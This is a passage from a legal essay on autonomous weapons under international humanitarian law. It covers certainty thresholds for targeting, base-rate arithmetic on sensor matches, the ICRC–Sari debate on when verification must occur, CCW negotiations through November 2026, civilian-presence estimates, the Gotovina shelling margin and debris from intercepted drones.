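The Protocol presumes civilian status "in case of doubt" but does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Read literally, it would prohibit an attack whenever there was any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way. National manuals and expert commentaries have adopted quite different standards, which Sari collects.

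The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol sets the strictest standard, requiring planners to call for more information even when there is only "slight doubt". Critics consider this unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. Norway permits an attack if the target is "more likely than not" to be lawful, which literally means any probability above 50%. The UK's manual presumes that a person is a civilian only when the doubt about their status is "substantial".

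The United States requires a good-faith belief that a target is lawful and rules out attacks based on speculation. Being a man of military age, for example, is not enough to make someone a target. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, who presented the revised manual as allowing commanders to act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Good faith describes the attacker's state of mind, so it is hard to compare with a probability and even harder to apply to software, which has no beliefs.

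Schmitt and Schauss argue against any single threshold of certainty. They think certainty must be judged together with the other circumstances of an attack. Sari agrees, and describes the required level as depending on the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification. This approach is attractive because attacking a lone vehicle in the desert should require less evidence than attacking a similar vehicle outside a crowded market, where a mistake could kill many more people.

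A valuable target can then be attacked on weaker evidence that it is lawful, as with object B in the earlier drone example. Suppose an attacker multiplies the target's value by the probability that it is lawful, multiplies the harm of a mistake by the probability that it is not, and attacks if the first result is larger. If the value and the harm are both 10, the target must be more than 50% likely to be lawful. If the value is 90 and the harm is still 10, just over 10% is enough. Schmitt and Schauss do not propose this calculation and warn against using their own formulae mechanically. But under any standard that accepts less certainty in return for more advantage, the pressure to act on weak evidence would be strongest for the targets that attackers most want to hit.

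One way to keep the benefit would be to require more certainty when a mistake would cause more harm, but to forbid any attack below a fixed minimum of certainty, however valuable the target. A manual can leave "reasonable certainty" undefined, but somebody has to enter an actual setting before launching an autonomous weapon, which makes the choice hard to avoid.

### When most of the vehicles are civilian

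That setting usually controls how closely an object must match the profile. The chance that a matching object is a lawful target also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on the roads are rocket launchers, and the weapon recognises 95% of launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will then match 19 launchers and about 10 of the 980 other vehicles, so about 66% of its matches will be launchers. In the table, only the number of other vehicles changes.

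| Other vehicles in the area | Launchers matched | Other vehicles matched | Chance that a match is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 980 | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 9,980 | 19 | 99.8 | 16% |

The weapon is the same in all three rows, so a commander who has only the 95% and 1% rates from a test report cannot tell how often it will be right on a particular road. Article 36 similarly notes that if a weapon attacks once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

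The more strikes there are, the more likely it is that at least one will hit something other than a launcher. Suppose that ten weapons each search a separate area like the one in the middle row, each attacks one match, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten hit launchers is 0.66 to the tenth power, or about 1.6%. On average, between three and four of the ten will hit something else. If the errors are not independent, perhaps because the software misclassifies one common model of lorry as a launcher, the mistakes will cluster, but the average stays the same.

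A 66% chance would satisfy "more likely than not" but probably not "reasonable certainty". To reach 95% in the middle row, the designers would have to cut false matches from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. For a 95% chance that all ten strikes hit launchers, they would need about one in ten thousand. A stricter match setting could help, but the weapon would then miss more launchers.

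A second check can greatly reduce false matches if it is independent of the first. If a different sensor with the same error rates examines all the matches, about 18 launchers pass both checks in each search, while another vehicle passes both only about once in ten searches. More than 99% of the vehicles that pass both checks are then launchers. But a second look with the same camera and the same profile will probably repeat the same mistakes, and so will a check by a neighbouring drone that runs the same software. Agreement among five such drones may therefore provide little more evidence than a match by one.

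All of these rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Real rates would vary with weather, terrain and the enemy's efforts to deceive the sensors, and tests on a clear range may well make them look better than they are.

### Targets whose status can change

The example assumes that a launcher looks different from other vehicles. Objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, usually do look distinctive. They also tend to stay military between the weapon's activation and its strike. The ICRC regards them as the least risky targets for autonomous weapons and wants a treaty to restrict the weapons to such targets.

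Objects that are military only by use or purpose are harder to verify. A lorry that carries soldiers to the front, or a hotel where they sleep, is a military objective only while the army is using it. The same lorry may carry a fleeing family an hour later. If a profile matches 95% of lorries with soldiers inside and 95% of those without, a match does not help the attacker distinguish between them. If 20 of 1,000 lorries are military, the chance that a matched one is military is 2%, the same as before the match.

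Purpose means future use, so the attacker has to judge what the enemy intends to do. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross looks the same as it did the week before. People can sometimes establish such facts by watching soldiers board a lorry and following it, and a drone could help. The evidence then concerns what has happened to that particular lorry rather than whether it matches a general profile, and it goes out of date as soon as the soldiers leave the lorry.

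People are even harder to verify as lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss mention someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and may be attacked while he does so, but he may not be attacked if he only wants to sell them for his own gain. In both examples, camera footage of the person's movements may not reveal their purpose.

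Soldiers can also stop being lawful targets within seconds. Attackers may not strike soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. A soldier putting down a rifle may resemble one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC warns that sending out large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could, depending on the circumstances, violate the ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

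Designers might respond by adding profiles of what the weapon must not strike, such as raised hands or a red cross, and this might save some lives. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians unless there is evidence otherwise, because an exclusion list requires them to show a sign the sensor can recognise. The list would not protect a wounded soldier lying in a position it didn't include.

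Human soldiers also misread surrender and injury, and the ICRC accepts that people already find these judgements difficult. It does not compare human and machine error rates, so it does not establish that people would always do better. It argues instead that there are far more ways for a person to show that they are no longer fighting than any profile is likely to cover.

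## Who must verify, and when: before activation or before the strike

Article 57 requires people to verify targets, but a weapon that finds its own targets does part of the verification. Lawyers disagree about how this affects the timing of the duty. Suppose again that an operator activates a loitering munition at noon and it dives on a radar at 12:40. The ICRC holds that the operator must have judged the strike lawful by noon, although nobody yet knew which radar the munition would find. Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying the radar until the munition has found it, so the munition has to complete the verification.

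### The case for judging at activation

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL operates only through decisions that people take. It concludes that people, whom the law binds, must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people have to judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

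By definition, nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so if only people may judge whether a strike is lawful, they must do so before activation. At that point they do not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that they must judge every possible strike, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before a strike.

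So the operator has to be satisfied at noon that any signal able to trigger the munition, anywhere in its search area, will come from a lawful target, and that striking that target will not cause excessive civilian harm. Nobody could judge this for a large city over a whole day. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and wants armed forces to use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants a human supervisor who can deactivate the weapon, or a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism if nobody can.

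### When the attack begins

The answer also depends on when an attack starts, which Additional Protocol I leaves open. Each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, the ICRC treats that as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. This fits its view that people must make the legal judgement. It also has a precedent in the 1996 rules on landmines, under which soldiers laying a mine must already meet several duties that usually apply to attacks, long before anyone sets the mine off.

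Diego Mauri, a lawyer whom Sari cites, puts the start of an attack later, when the weapon system releases force against a selected target. Boulanin and colleagues discuss several possible starts, including activation, the moment when the weapon identifies something as a potential target, and the moment when it selects that target for force.

If the attack on the radar begins at noon, the munition spends the next 40 minutes carrying out an attack that somebody has already launched. The law still requires people to cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that it is unlawful. If the attack begins at 12:40, the duty to verify the target before attacking still applies while the munition searches, and perhaps only the munition can check the target then.

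Oddly, under the ICRC's answer, a munition that finds no radar and falls into the sea has made no attack, because it engaged nothing, although the same activation would have begun an attack if a radar had switched on. But the answer does tie each attack to a human decision, even though a swarm of thirty munitions could make thirty attacks after a single decision. If each attack began only when a munition fired, there might be no person deciding anything at that moment. Jonathan Kwik, another lawyer whom Sari cites, traces much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons to differing views of what counts as one attack. He notes that the narrowest view, which treats each firing as a separate attack, would essentially rule the weapons out.

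### Sari's reply

Sari accepts that IHL binds people, but he rejects the ICRC's conclusion about timing. He argues that verification concerns a particular object, which the munition has not yet found at activation. The operator can choose a category of lawful target, approve the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. But no one can confirm that an object belongs to the category until the munition finds it.

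Attackers also need actual targets before they can fully compare civilian harm with military advantage or choose the least dangerous of several targets. Sari therefore considers activation the wrong legal moment to complete most precautions.

Sari also has to show that a machine may perform part of the duty. Article 57 identifies who owes the duty but does not restrict the instruments they may use. Sari adds that the French version of the treaty, unlike the English and Spanish, refers to planners with a phrase that is not limited to natural persons. This is weak support, because treaty versions in different languages are presumed to mean the same thing.

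The presumption of civilian status in case of doubt is a harder problem for Sari. Damian Copeland, whose book on legal reviews Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" refer to human thinking, so a state may insist that people perform these functions. Sari replies that the presumption prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, whether a person or a machine applies it. In his view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low gives effect to the rule.

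That works only if low confidence in the software corresponds to real doubt about the target. In the earlier example of rocket launchers on a road, 96% of the classifier's matches were correct when there were few other vehicles, and 16% when there were many. A commander who knew about the traffic would have serious doubts in the second case, while the software might report the same confidence in both. For the weapon to apply the presumption, its designers or operators would have to give it information about the surroundings as well as the object.

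Sari also thinks that the ICRC cannot separate technical tasks from legal ones, because when the munition compares a signal with its library, it gathers information and tests that information's reliability, which are both parts of verification. The ICRC could answer that a soldier's binoculars also supply information for a legal judgement without making one. On that view, a person must have judged the instrument good enough for this attack, and the ICRC's position paper asks for that judgement.

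The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. The ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, and it says that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets must itself collect and evaluate information afterwards.

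The ICRC can partly answer the complaint about advance classification, because it makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature, the only targets it would allow. On collecting information after activation, it can point to the human supervisor it wants for these weapons. But that second answer exposes a gap in its inference that people can judge only before activation. An autonomous weapon needs no human intervention after activation, though a person may still be able to intervene. An operator who watches the munition's video feed and can abort the dive at 12:39 can still make a legal judgement about the actual radar. The inference holds for weapons without a link and for strikes too fast to supervise, but not for every supervised weapon, and by the ICRC's own account almost all the autonomous weapons in use have a supervisor.

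### Whether the ICRC's premise outlaws all such weapons

Sari argues that the ICRC's premise has a consequence the ICRC does not accept. If people must make every legal determination before activation, and the weapon can confirm the particular target only after activation, then no one can use any autonomous weapon lawfully. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the rest.

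The ICRC can avoid the conclusion if an advance judgement about every possible target is enough. Suppose an operator knows that, for the next hour, every ship able to trigger the weapon in a stretch of sea will be an enemy warship with no civilian vessels nearby. The operator does not know which ship the weapon will hit, but knows it will be a lawful target. Individuation matters less here, because a mix-up between two ships would still lead to a lawful strike.

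The Dragomir Milošević ruling about zones does not rule out this answer, because the operator relies on both the character of the zone and the claim that nothing else in it can set off the weapon.

The claim becomes less secure as the area and the duration grow. Suppose that civilian vehicles able to trigger a weapon enter its search area at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour. For an area $A$ and a duration $T$, the chance that none enters is:

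$$P=e^{-\lambda AT}$$

If the rate is 0.001, the chance is 99% for a one-hour search of 10 square kilometres. It falls to about 79% if the weapon searches the same area for a day, and to about 9% if it searches 100 square kilometres for a day. The rate is invented, and the weapon will not necessarily hit a vehicle that enters. But the example shows why a commander could vouch in advance for a short search of a small area and not for a long search of a large one with the same weapon.

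Even within narrow limits, the judgement can turn out wrong, since a warship may surrender after the weapon is activated. But Article 57 imposes duties of conduct, and an operator who had good reason to expect only lawful targets would not have breached them. Sari's charge therefore succeeds against the broad claim that people must personally make every legal determination about each target, but not against the more modest claim that a person must have good grounds, before activation, for expecting every strike to be lawful.

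Limits on area and time help less if the operator cannot predict how the weapon itself will behave. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that nobody programmed directly but that arise from the units' interactions. Users would have to predict this behaviour with probability distributions, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that such swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That conclusion is premature, because gunners also use probabilities to predict where shells will land, and a swarm whose errors testers have measured in realistic conditions may be predictable enough. The ICRC's objection is much stronger if the units behave differently together than they did in tests, because the measured probabilities may no longer apply.

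### Where the two positions lead to different results

The two sides require similar things of a commander in many ordinary cases, and neither allows people to transfer their responsibility to the machine. According to the Lieber Institute article, a commander may give a verification task to a system only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. The commander makes that judgement before activation, too.

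The ICRC and Sari disagree about cases where the machine might detect something that nobody could have known at activation. Suppose a drone takes off at noon, detects soldiers boarding a civilian lorry at 12:20, follows it and attacks at 12:40. The ICRC's view implies that the drone should not have attacked without a human judgement, however good its software, because nobody could have judged at noon that this lorry would be a military objective. Sari would allow the attack if the software could establish the facts as reliably as the law requires of people. He says the answer depends on the technology and the circumstances, and he does not claim that any existing weapon meets that standard.

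Sari and the ICRC also treat speed differently. Sari argues that, all else being equal, people must take part in verification if it is feasible for them to do so and they can verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But he lets the attacker take into account the military disadvantage of delay. If a rocket launcher will leave in two minutes and a human review takes three, the review may not be feasible. The ICRC would also ask whether the attacker could have used another weapon that left time for a person to intervene. If so, the attacker may have been obliged to use that weapon, and cannot use the autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse.

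The ICRC's test is safer here. If attackers can choose a weapon too fast for human review and then cite its speed to justify having none, their choice of weapon determines how much checking the law requires. Sari's approach does at least require the attacker to show that the machine is good enough at the task. It is also more flexible if software one day identifies some targets better than tired people do.

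### A duty to exercise discretion

In a 2016 book chapter, the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC avoids. They reason that attackers must exercise discretion in each case and that automated systems cannot do so. Better sensors would not answer this argument, because it concerns how the attacker decides as well as who gets hit. Similarly, a judge who must hear each case on its merits does not meet that duty by writing a rule in advance, even if the rule nearly always gives the right verdict.

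Without exceptions, the argument would rule out weapons that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx close-in weapon system, which entered service in 1980. It would also rule out automatic contact mines at sea, which states restricted in 1907 but did not ban outright. A defender of the argument could reply that an incoming missile is plainly military, so deciding to shoot it down requires no discretion. But then the need for discretion depends on the circumstances, and the argument supports banning autonomous weapons only where they call for judgement.

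The philosopher Nathan Wood argued along similar lines in December 2025 that the principle of distinction regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. The use of a munition might comply with the principle over empty sea but violate it over a town. IHL does prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but that prohibition also depends on use, because the ICRC tests such weapons by asking whether users could comply with the law in the weapon's normal or expected circumstances. Wood's argument is a good reason not to infer from the principle of distinction that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it does not settle whether attackers owe a separate duty of discretion.

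### Three ways to comply after activation

If some legal duties remain after activation, somebody has to plan how to meet them. Sari identifies three options, and each has a cost.

The weapon can send what its sensors have detected to a person and return the decision to them. At 12:39, the munition would send the operator an image of the radar and its surroundings and wait for an answer. This lets the operator judge the actual target, but it needs a working link and slows the attack. The Lieber Institute article calls this approach operationally self-defeating.

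A 20-second delay for an operator's review may matter little when one munition is circling a fixed radar. But if one operator must spend 20 seconds on each of thirty munitions, the reviews take ten minutes. Finishing them within one minute would require ten operators, all with working links. The delay could defeat the purpose of a saturation attack. It is also unclear whether 20 seconds is enough for a person to notice a mistake.

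The attacker can instead delegate the remaining assessments to the weapon. The weapon could then attack without a link or waiting, but its software would have to meet the legal standard that applies to people. It may be able to match a radar signal. Proportionality is much harder because it requires a contextual judgement of value. Sari reports near-universal agreement that it is among the most difficult rules to apply, and he thinks present AI systems are not sophisticated enough to apply it.

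The third option is to make the weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, so that it never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. This gate makes the fewest technical demands, but it would rule out many lawful attacks, since the law allows some incidental harm. Sari notes that avoiding all damage to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding harm to people. The weapon might have to spare a radar beside a farm shed, for example, even with nobody nearby. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect every radar by parking an empty civilian car next to it.

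A rule to disengage near civilians also requires a weapon that can detect them. A munition that senses only radar emissions cannot detect a family sheltering beside the transmitter, so the rule would never take effect. Such a munition would need another sensor, or someone would have to exclude areas with civilians before launch, as the ICRC proposes. A commander could do both, using the weapon only in areas believed to be free of civilians and making it turn away if it detects any.

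### What the draft texts require of people

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts had a mandate, quoted in a United Nations transcript, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". Its chair revised a draft, called the "rolling text", as the talks went on.

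The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to Sari, the version of 5 June 2026 keeps this description and excludes systems for which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. A weapon still fits the description if people choose a set of potential targets or the characteristics of those targets.

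The June text states that human judgement and control are needed to uphold compliance with international law. It adds that this does not imply constant direct control, and that the appropriate level depends on the context and the weapon. In 2025, the chair had asked delegations whether people can exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

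The June text is unclear about who must verify and when. Paragraph 12A puts the weapons under accountable commanders and calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment without performing every part of it, or that people must make every legal assessment themselves. He defends the first reading because the second would make all the weapons unlawful, while other paragraphs assume that armed forces may use some of them. The text also allows an intermediate reading, in which a person must assess before activation whether the weapon's likely strikes will be lawful. That person would have to make a substantive legal assessment but would not have to inspect every target.

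At one of the group's meetings, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond IHL and should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Other states wanted new rules to close what they saw as gaps in accountability, the chair told reporters in March 2026, according to ThePrint.

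The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the experts' July draft of their final report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Like the June text, the draft required human judgement and control and listed four specific measures for putting them into practice. It would also have prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if the user could not anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires.

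The December rolling text limited the weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July draft dropped that limit and had no ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed adding both. The limit matters to the ICRC's wider argument because advance judgement is most plausible for warships and military radars, whose status seldom changes before the strike. Without the limit, a text could require human control and still allow searches for targets that nobody can reliably judge in advance.

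The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that they agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal nature. The adopted wording on human control may differ from the July draft, since delegates could still change it at the final session. Agreed elements would not bind states by themselves. A legal duty would require a treaty that states had joined or an existing rule of IHL.

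### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

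The United States did not support binding rules. In 2022 it had led a group of states that proposed a paper of principles and good practices. Russia went further during the conference, where its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying the Guardian, also describes Russia as drawing out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It lists Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

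After overnight talks, the conference agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. A group of governmental experts has two more years to develop an instrument and may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, A News reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

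In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so a single state cannot block them, but a resolution of this kind does not create a treaty. States that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines. Many judged the CCW's 1996 rules on mines too weak and concluded a separate ban the following year, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

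## Where civilians are, and how long that knowledge lasts

Anyone judging a strike, at any stage, has to know who else is near the target. Civilian separation means that no civilians or civilian objects are inside the area of effect, which is all the ground that blast and fragments could reach, allowing for where the weapon might land. If any are inside it, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage.

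### Lists, maps, habits and cameras

A no-strike list records places that planners must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Buildings usually change use slowly, so an entry may stay correct for years. A missing entry proves much less, because the place may never have been reported. The main American targeting database listed the school in Minab as a naval facility. The list covers only buildings, so it won't show a family sheltering in a disused factory.

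Maps and census figures show where people live, so they are a better guide to where people are at night than during the day. War makes these sources less reliable, since people flee some districts and crowd into others. A metro station marked on the map as a transport stop may hold hundreds of people during an air raid.

Analysts can learn a place's daily routine, or pattern of life, by watching it for days or weeks. They can find out, for instance, when a factory shift ends or which road the school bus takes. This pattern does not reliably predict where people will be on an unusual day. On 2 November 2026, bombs struck Komyshuvakha in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to collect humanitarian aid. According to Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026), Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead, and United Nations monitors had already confirmed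 dozens of them as civilians. The count does not show whether the attackers knew about the gathering, but weeks of earlier observation might not have revealed it.

An attack also disrupts the pattern. Sirens send people to shelters, and rescue workers go to where the first bombs fell. If a barrage arrives in waves, the later weapons reach a town whose residents are no longer where they were an hour before.

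Watching an area through a drone's camera or binoculars can show who is there now, except for people indoors or under trees. That information starts to go out of date as soon as the watching stops. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves.

### How quickly a clear view expires

Suppose a camera shows that the area of effect around a radar is empty, and that civilians enter it at random at an average of two arrivals an hour. The formula for vehicles entering a search area also applies here, so the chance that no civilian has entered after $t$ hours is $e^{-2t}$. That is about 90% after 3 minutes, 37% after 30 minutes and under 1% after two and a half hours. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance that no one had entered could rely on the image for about a minute and a half.

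The rate is invented, and real places may not meet the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the area is empty at the start, so if there is a one-in-ten chance that the camera missed someone in a barn, every figure falls by a tenth. It also assumes that people arrive independently. If they come in families of four, two people an hour means one family every two hours, and the chance that nobody has entered after 30 minutes rises to 78%, although a mistake would then endanger four people. Finally, it assumes that the rate is constant. A daily average of two people an hour may include twelve in the hour when a school closes, and at that rate the chance that nobody arrives within 30 minutes is about 0.25%.

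People leave as well as arrive, so the chance that the area is empty is higher than the chance that nobody has entered since the picture was taken. If visitors stay for 15 minutes on average, the chance that it is empty levels off at about 61% as the picture ages. By then the picture adds nothing to what the attacker knows about how busy the place usually is.

Continued observation makes a bigger difference than any of these refinements. If the camera stays on the area and detects nine in ten arrivals, undetected arrivals average only 0.2 an hour. After 30 minutes with nobody seen, the chance that the area is still empty is about 90%, the same as with a three-minute-old photograph. An operator who sees someone can also call off the strike, provided commit time has not passed. If nobody can stop the weapon during its last three minutes of flight, there is still a nearly 10% chance that someone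 will walk in during those minutes, however good the camera is.

Large attacks need much fresher information. If thirty munitions attack thirty such places, each using a three-minute-old picture, the chance that all thirty are still empty is only about 5%, assuming that arrivals at different places are independent. With ten-second-old pictures, it is about 85%. Pictures that fresh would require each munition, or someone in contact with it, to monitor its target almost until impact and be able to act on what the camera shows. Munitions that fly to stored coordinates without a link cannot do this.

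### Saturation in a town

Size alone does not make a saturation attack unlawful, since sixty drones can all be aimed at one air-defence battery. But Article 51(5)(a), which bans area bombardment, forbids attackers to treat clearly separated military objectives as one when they are in a town or similar concentration of civilians.

A town has a battery, a rail depot and a barracks, each about a kilometre from the next with houses in between. A planner who sends twenty drones at each site is aiming at three objectives, but one who spreads the same sixty drones evenly over "the military district" to overwhelm its defences makes the houses part of the target. The rule would not cover a similar attack on three warships far out at sea, because no civilians are concentrated around them. The Protocol gives no minimum distance for "clearly separated", so two gun positions at opposite ends of one street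 are a harder case.

The ban on area bombardment does not clearly cover swarms. An operator who activates thirty munitions over the town has drawn one search area around all three objectives, but each munition strikes only something that matches its target profile. On a literal reading, the operator has not treated the whole area as one objective. However, the 1996 rules on landmines apply the ban to mines, which suggests that an attacker cannot avoid it just by using weapons that a target sets off.

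The operator could also violate the general ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions addresses a similar danger through design requirements. Its ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

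### The 200-metre margin in the Gotovina case

Shells can also land all over a town when gunners aim at lawful targets, and judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whether such a spread proved an unlawful attack. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns. The trial judges treated every shell that fell within 200 metres of a legitimate target as aimed at that target, and any farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They found the shelling indiscriminate and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison. On appeal, ICTY (2012) reversed the finding on the shelling by three votes to two, and acquitted him.

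The trial judges had heard three estimates of accuracy. Konings, a Dutch artillery officer, said that when a comparable gun fired at a target 14.5 kilometres away, internal factors could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range. External factors such as muzzle velocity, wind, air temperature and air density could each shift it by 18 to 60 metres. The Croatian artillery chief estimated an error of 70 to 75 metres in range at 26 kilometres. A UN officer with artillery experience considered a first shot within 400 metres acceptable. The ICTY's appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard. The trial judges had not linked it to any of the evidence, and had applied it to all four towns although the guns' distance from them varied by up to eight kilometres.

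The margin depends heavily on how Konings's figures are combined. If the four external factors each add 60 metres and every error pushes the shell the same way, the total is 295 metres. If the errors are independent and are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the total is about 132 metres. The same testimony can therefore support a margin well above or well below 200 metres, even before allowing for the longer ranges at which the Croatian guns fired.

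Without a reliable margin, the majority could not rule out that gunners had aimed every shell at a legitimate target, including, in Knin, moving military vehicles. In a dissent partly reprinted in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Judge Carmel Agius accused the majority of assuming that the gunners could hit a moving police car while excusing misses of hundreds of metres against fixed targets whose coordinates they had. His objection has some force, although one hit on a car could be luck.

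The reversal meant that the prosecution had failed to prove the shelling unlawful beyond reasonable doubt, not that the shelling was lawful. The ICTY judges expressly took no position on whether using weapons with particular error ranges would be lawful. The trial judges' rule was also weak evidence in Gotovina's favour, because a shell that lands 150 metres from a barracks may have been aimed at a house, or at the barracks in a disproportionate attack.

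A planner who draws a 200-metre circle around a target and treats everyone outside it as safe makes a similar mistake. The planner needs error measurements for that weapon, at that range and in similar weather. A circle may also be the wrong shape, because Konings put the internal error at up to 55 metres in range but only five metres to the side.

Investigators still use the distance between an impact and a possible target to judge whether the attacker was aiming at it. *Out of Control*, by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, describes a missile in Ukraine that wounded 42 civilians about 800 metres from the square where a funeral ceremony was due to take place. The group considers that distance far beyond any plausible aiming error for the type of weapon. This may be right for a missile in normal flight, but jamming or damage could carry one farther off course. If the ceremony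 was the target, the attacker's information was also out of date, because the mourners had already partly dispersed.

### Jammed, damaged and intercepted weapons

If a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour loses its navigation two minutes from the target and continues five degrees off course, it comes down about 500 metres from the target. If the defenders destroy it at an altitude of 1,000 metres, the wreckage can travel about 700 metres horizontally before it lands, ignoring air resistance. The warhead may still be live, and parts of the interceptor fall too.

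Large barrages produce a lot of wreckage. Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026) cites Ukrainian Air Force figures for an overnight attack in early June, when Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles. Of these, 33 drones and 33 missiles struck 38 locations, leaving 663 weapons that did not. Some may have crashed in open country, but the attacker could not count on that. On 1 December, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), a drone or drone debris fell directly in front of a residential high-rise in Kyiv, and residents reported seeing the bodies of passers-by.

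The ICRC maintains that people who use an autonomous weapon must understand how it reacts to deception, countermeasures and other defensive action. It compares this with guided bombs, where an attacker needs to know whether the bomb steers by satellite or laser to judge how false satellite signals or a smokescreen will affect it. An attacker planning a saturation attack would find it especially hard to claim not to know how defences will affect the weapons, because the attacker sends hundreds of them expecting the defence to stop most. A planner who has estimated these losses to decide how many weapons to launch can hardly leave them out when estimating civilian harm.

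If the planned route crosses 20 kilometres of a defended city, the attacker can foresee that some wreckage will land on homes. The attacker can reply that the defenders choose where to intercept, and that nobody could predict which building the wreckage would hit. That reply may well succeed for a particular building, but it is much weaker as a defence of the route. The attacker could route the weapons over fields or water where feasible, or fit fuses that disarm the warhead when navigation fails.

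Article 58 requires defenders, to the maximum extent feasible, to try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other precautions, such as providing shelters. A battery that protects a capital may have to stand close to it, so its presence there does not by itself prove a breach. Because defensive fire also counts as an attack, the battery's crew should consider where interceptors will fall, although letting a warhead through could easily do more harm. A defender's breach does not release the attacker from the duty to take precautions, as Article 51(8) makes explicit for breaches such as using civilians as shields.

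### Civilian casualties in Ukraine

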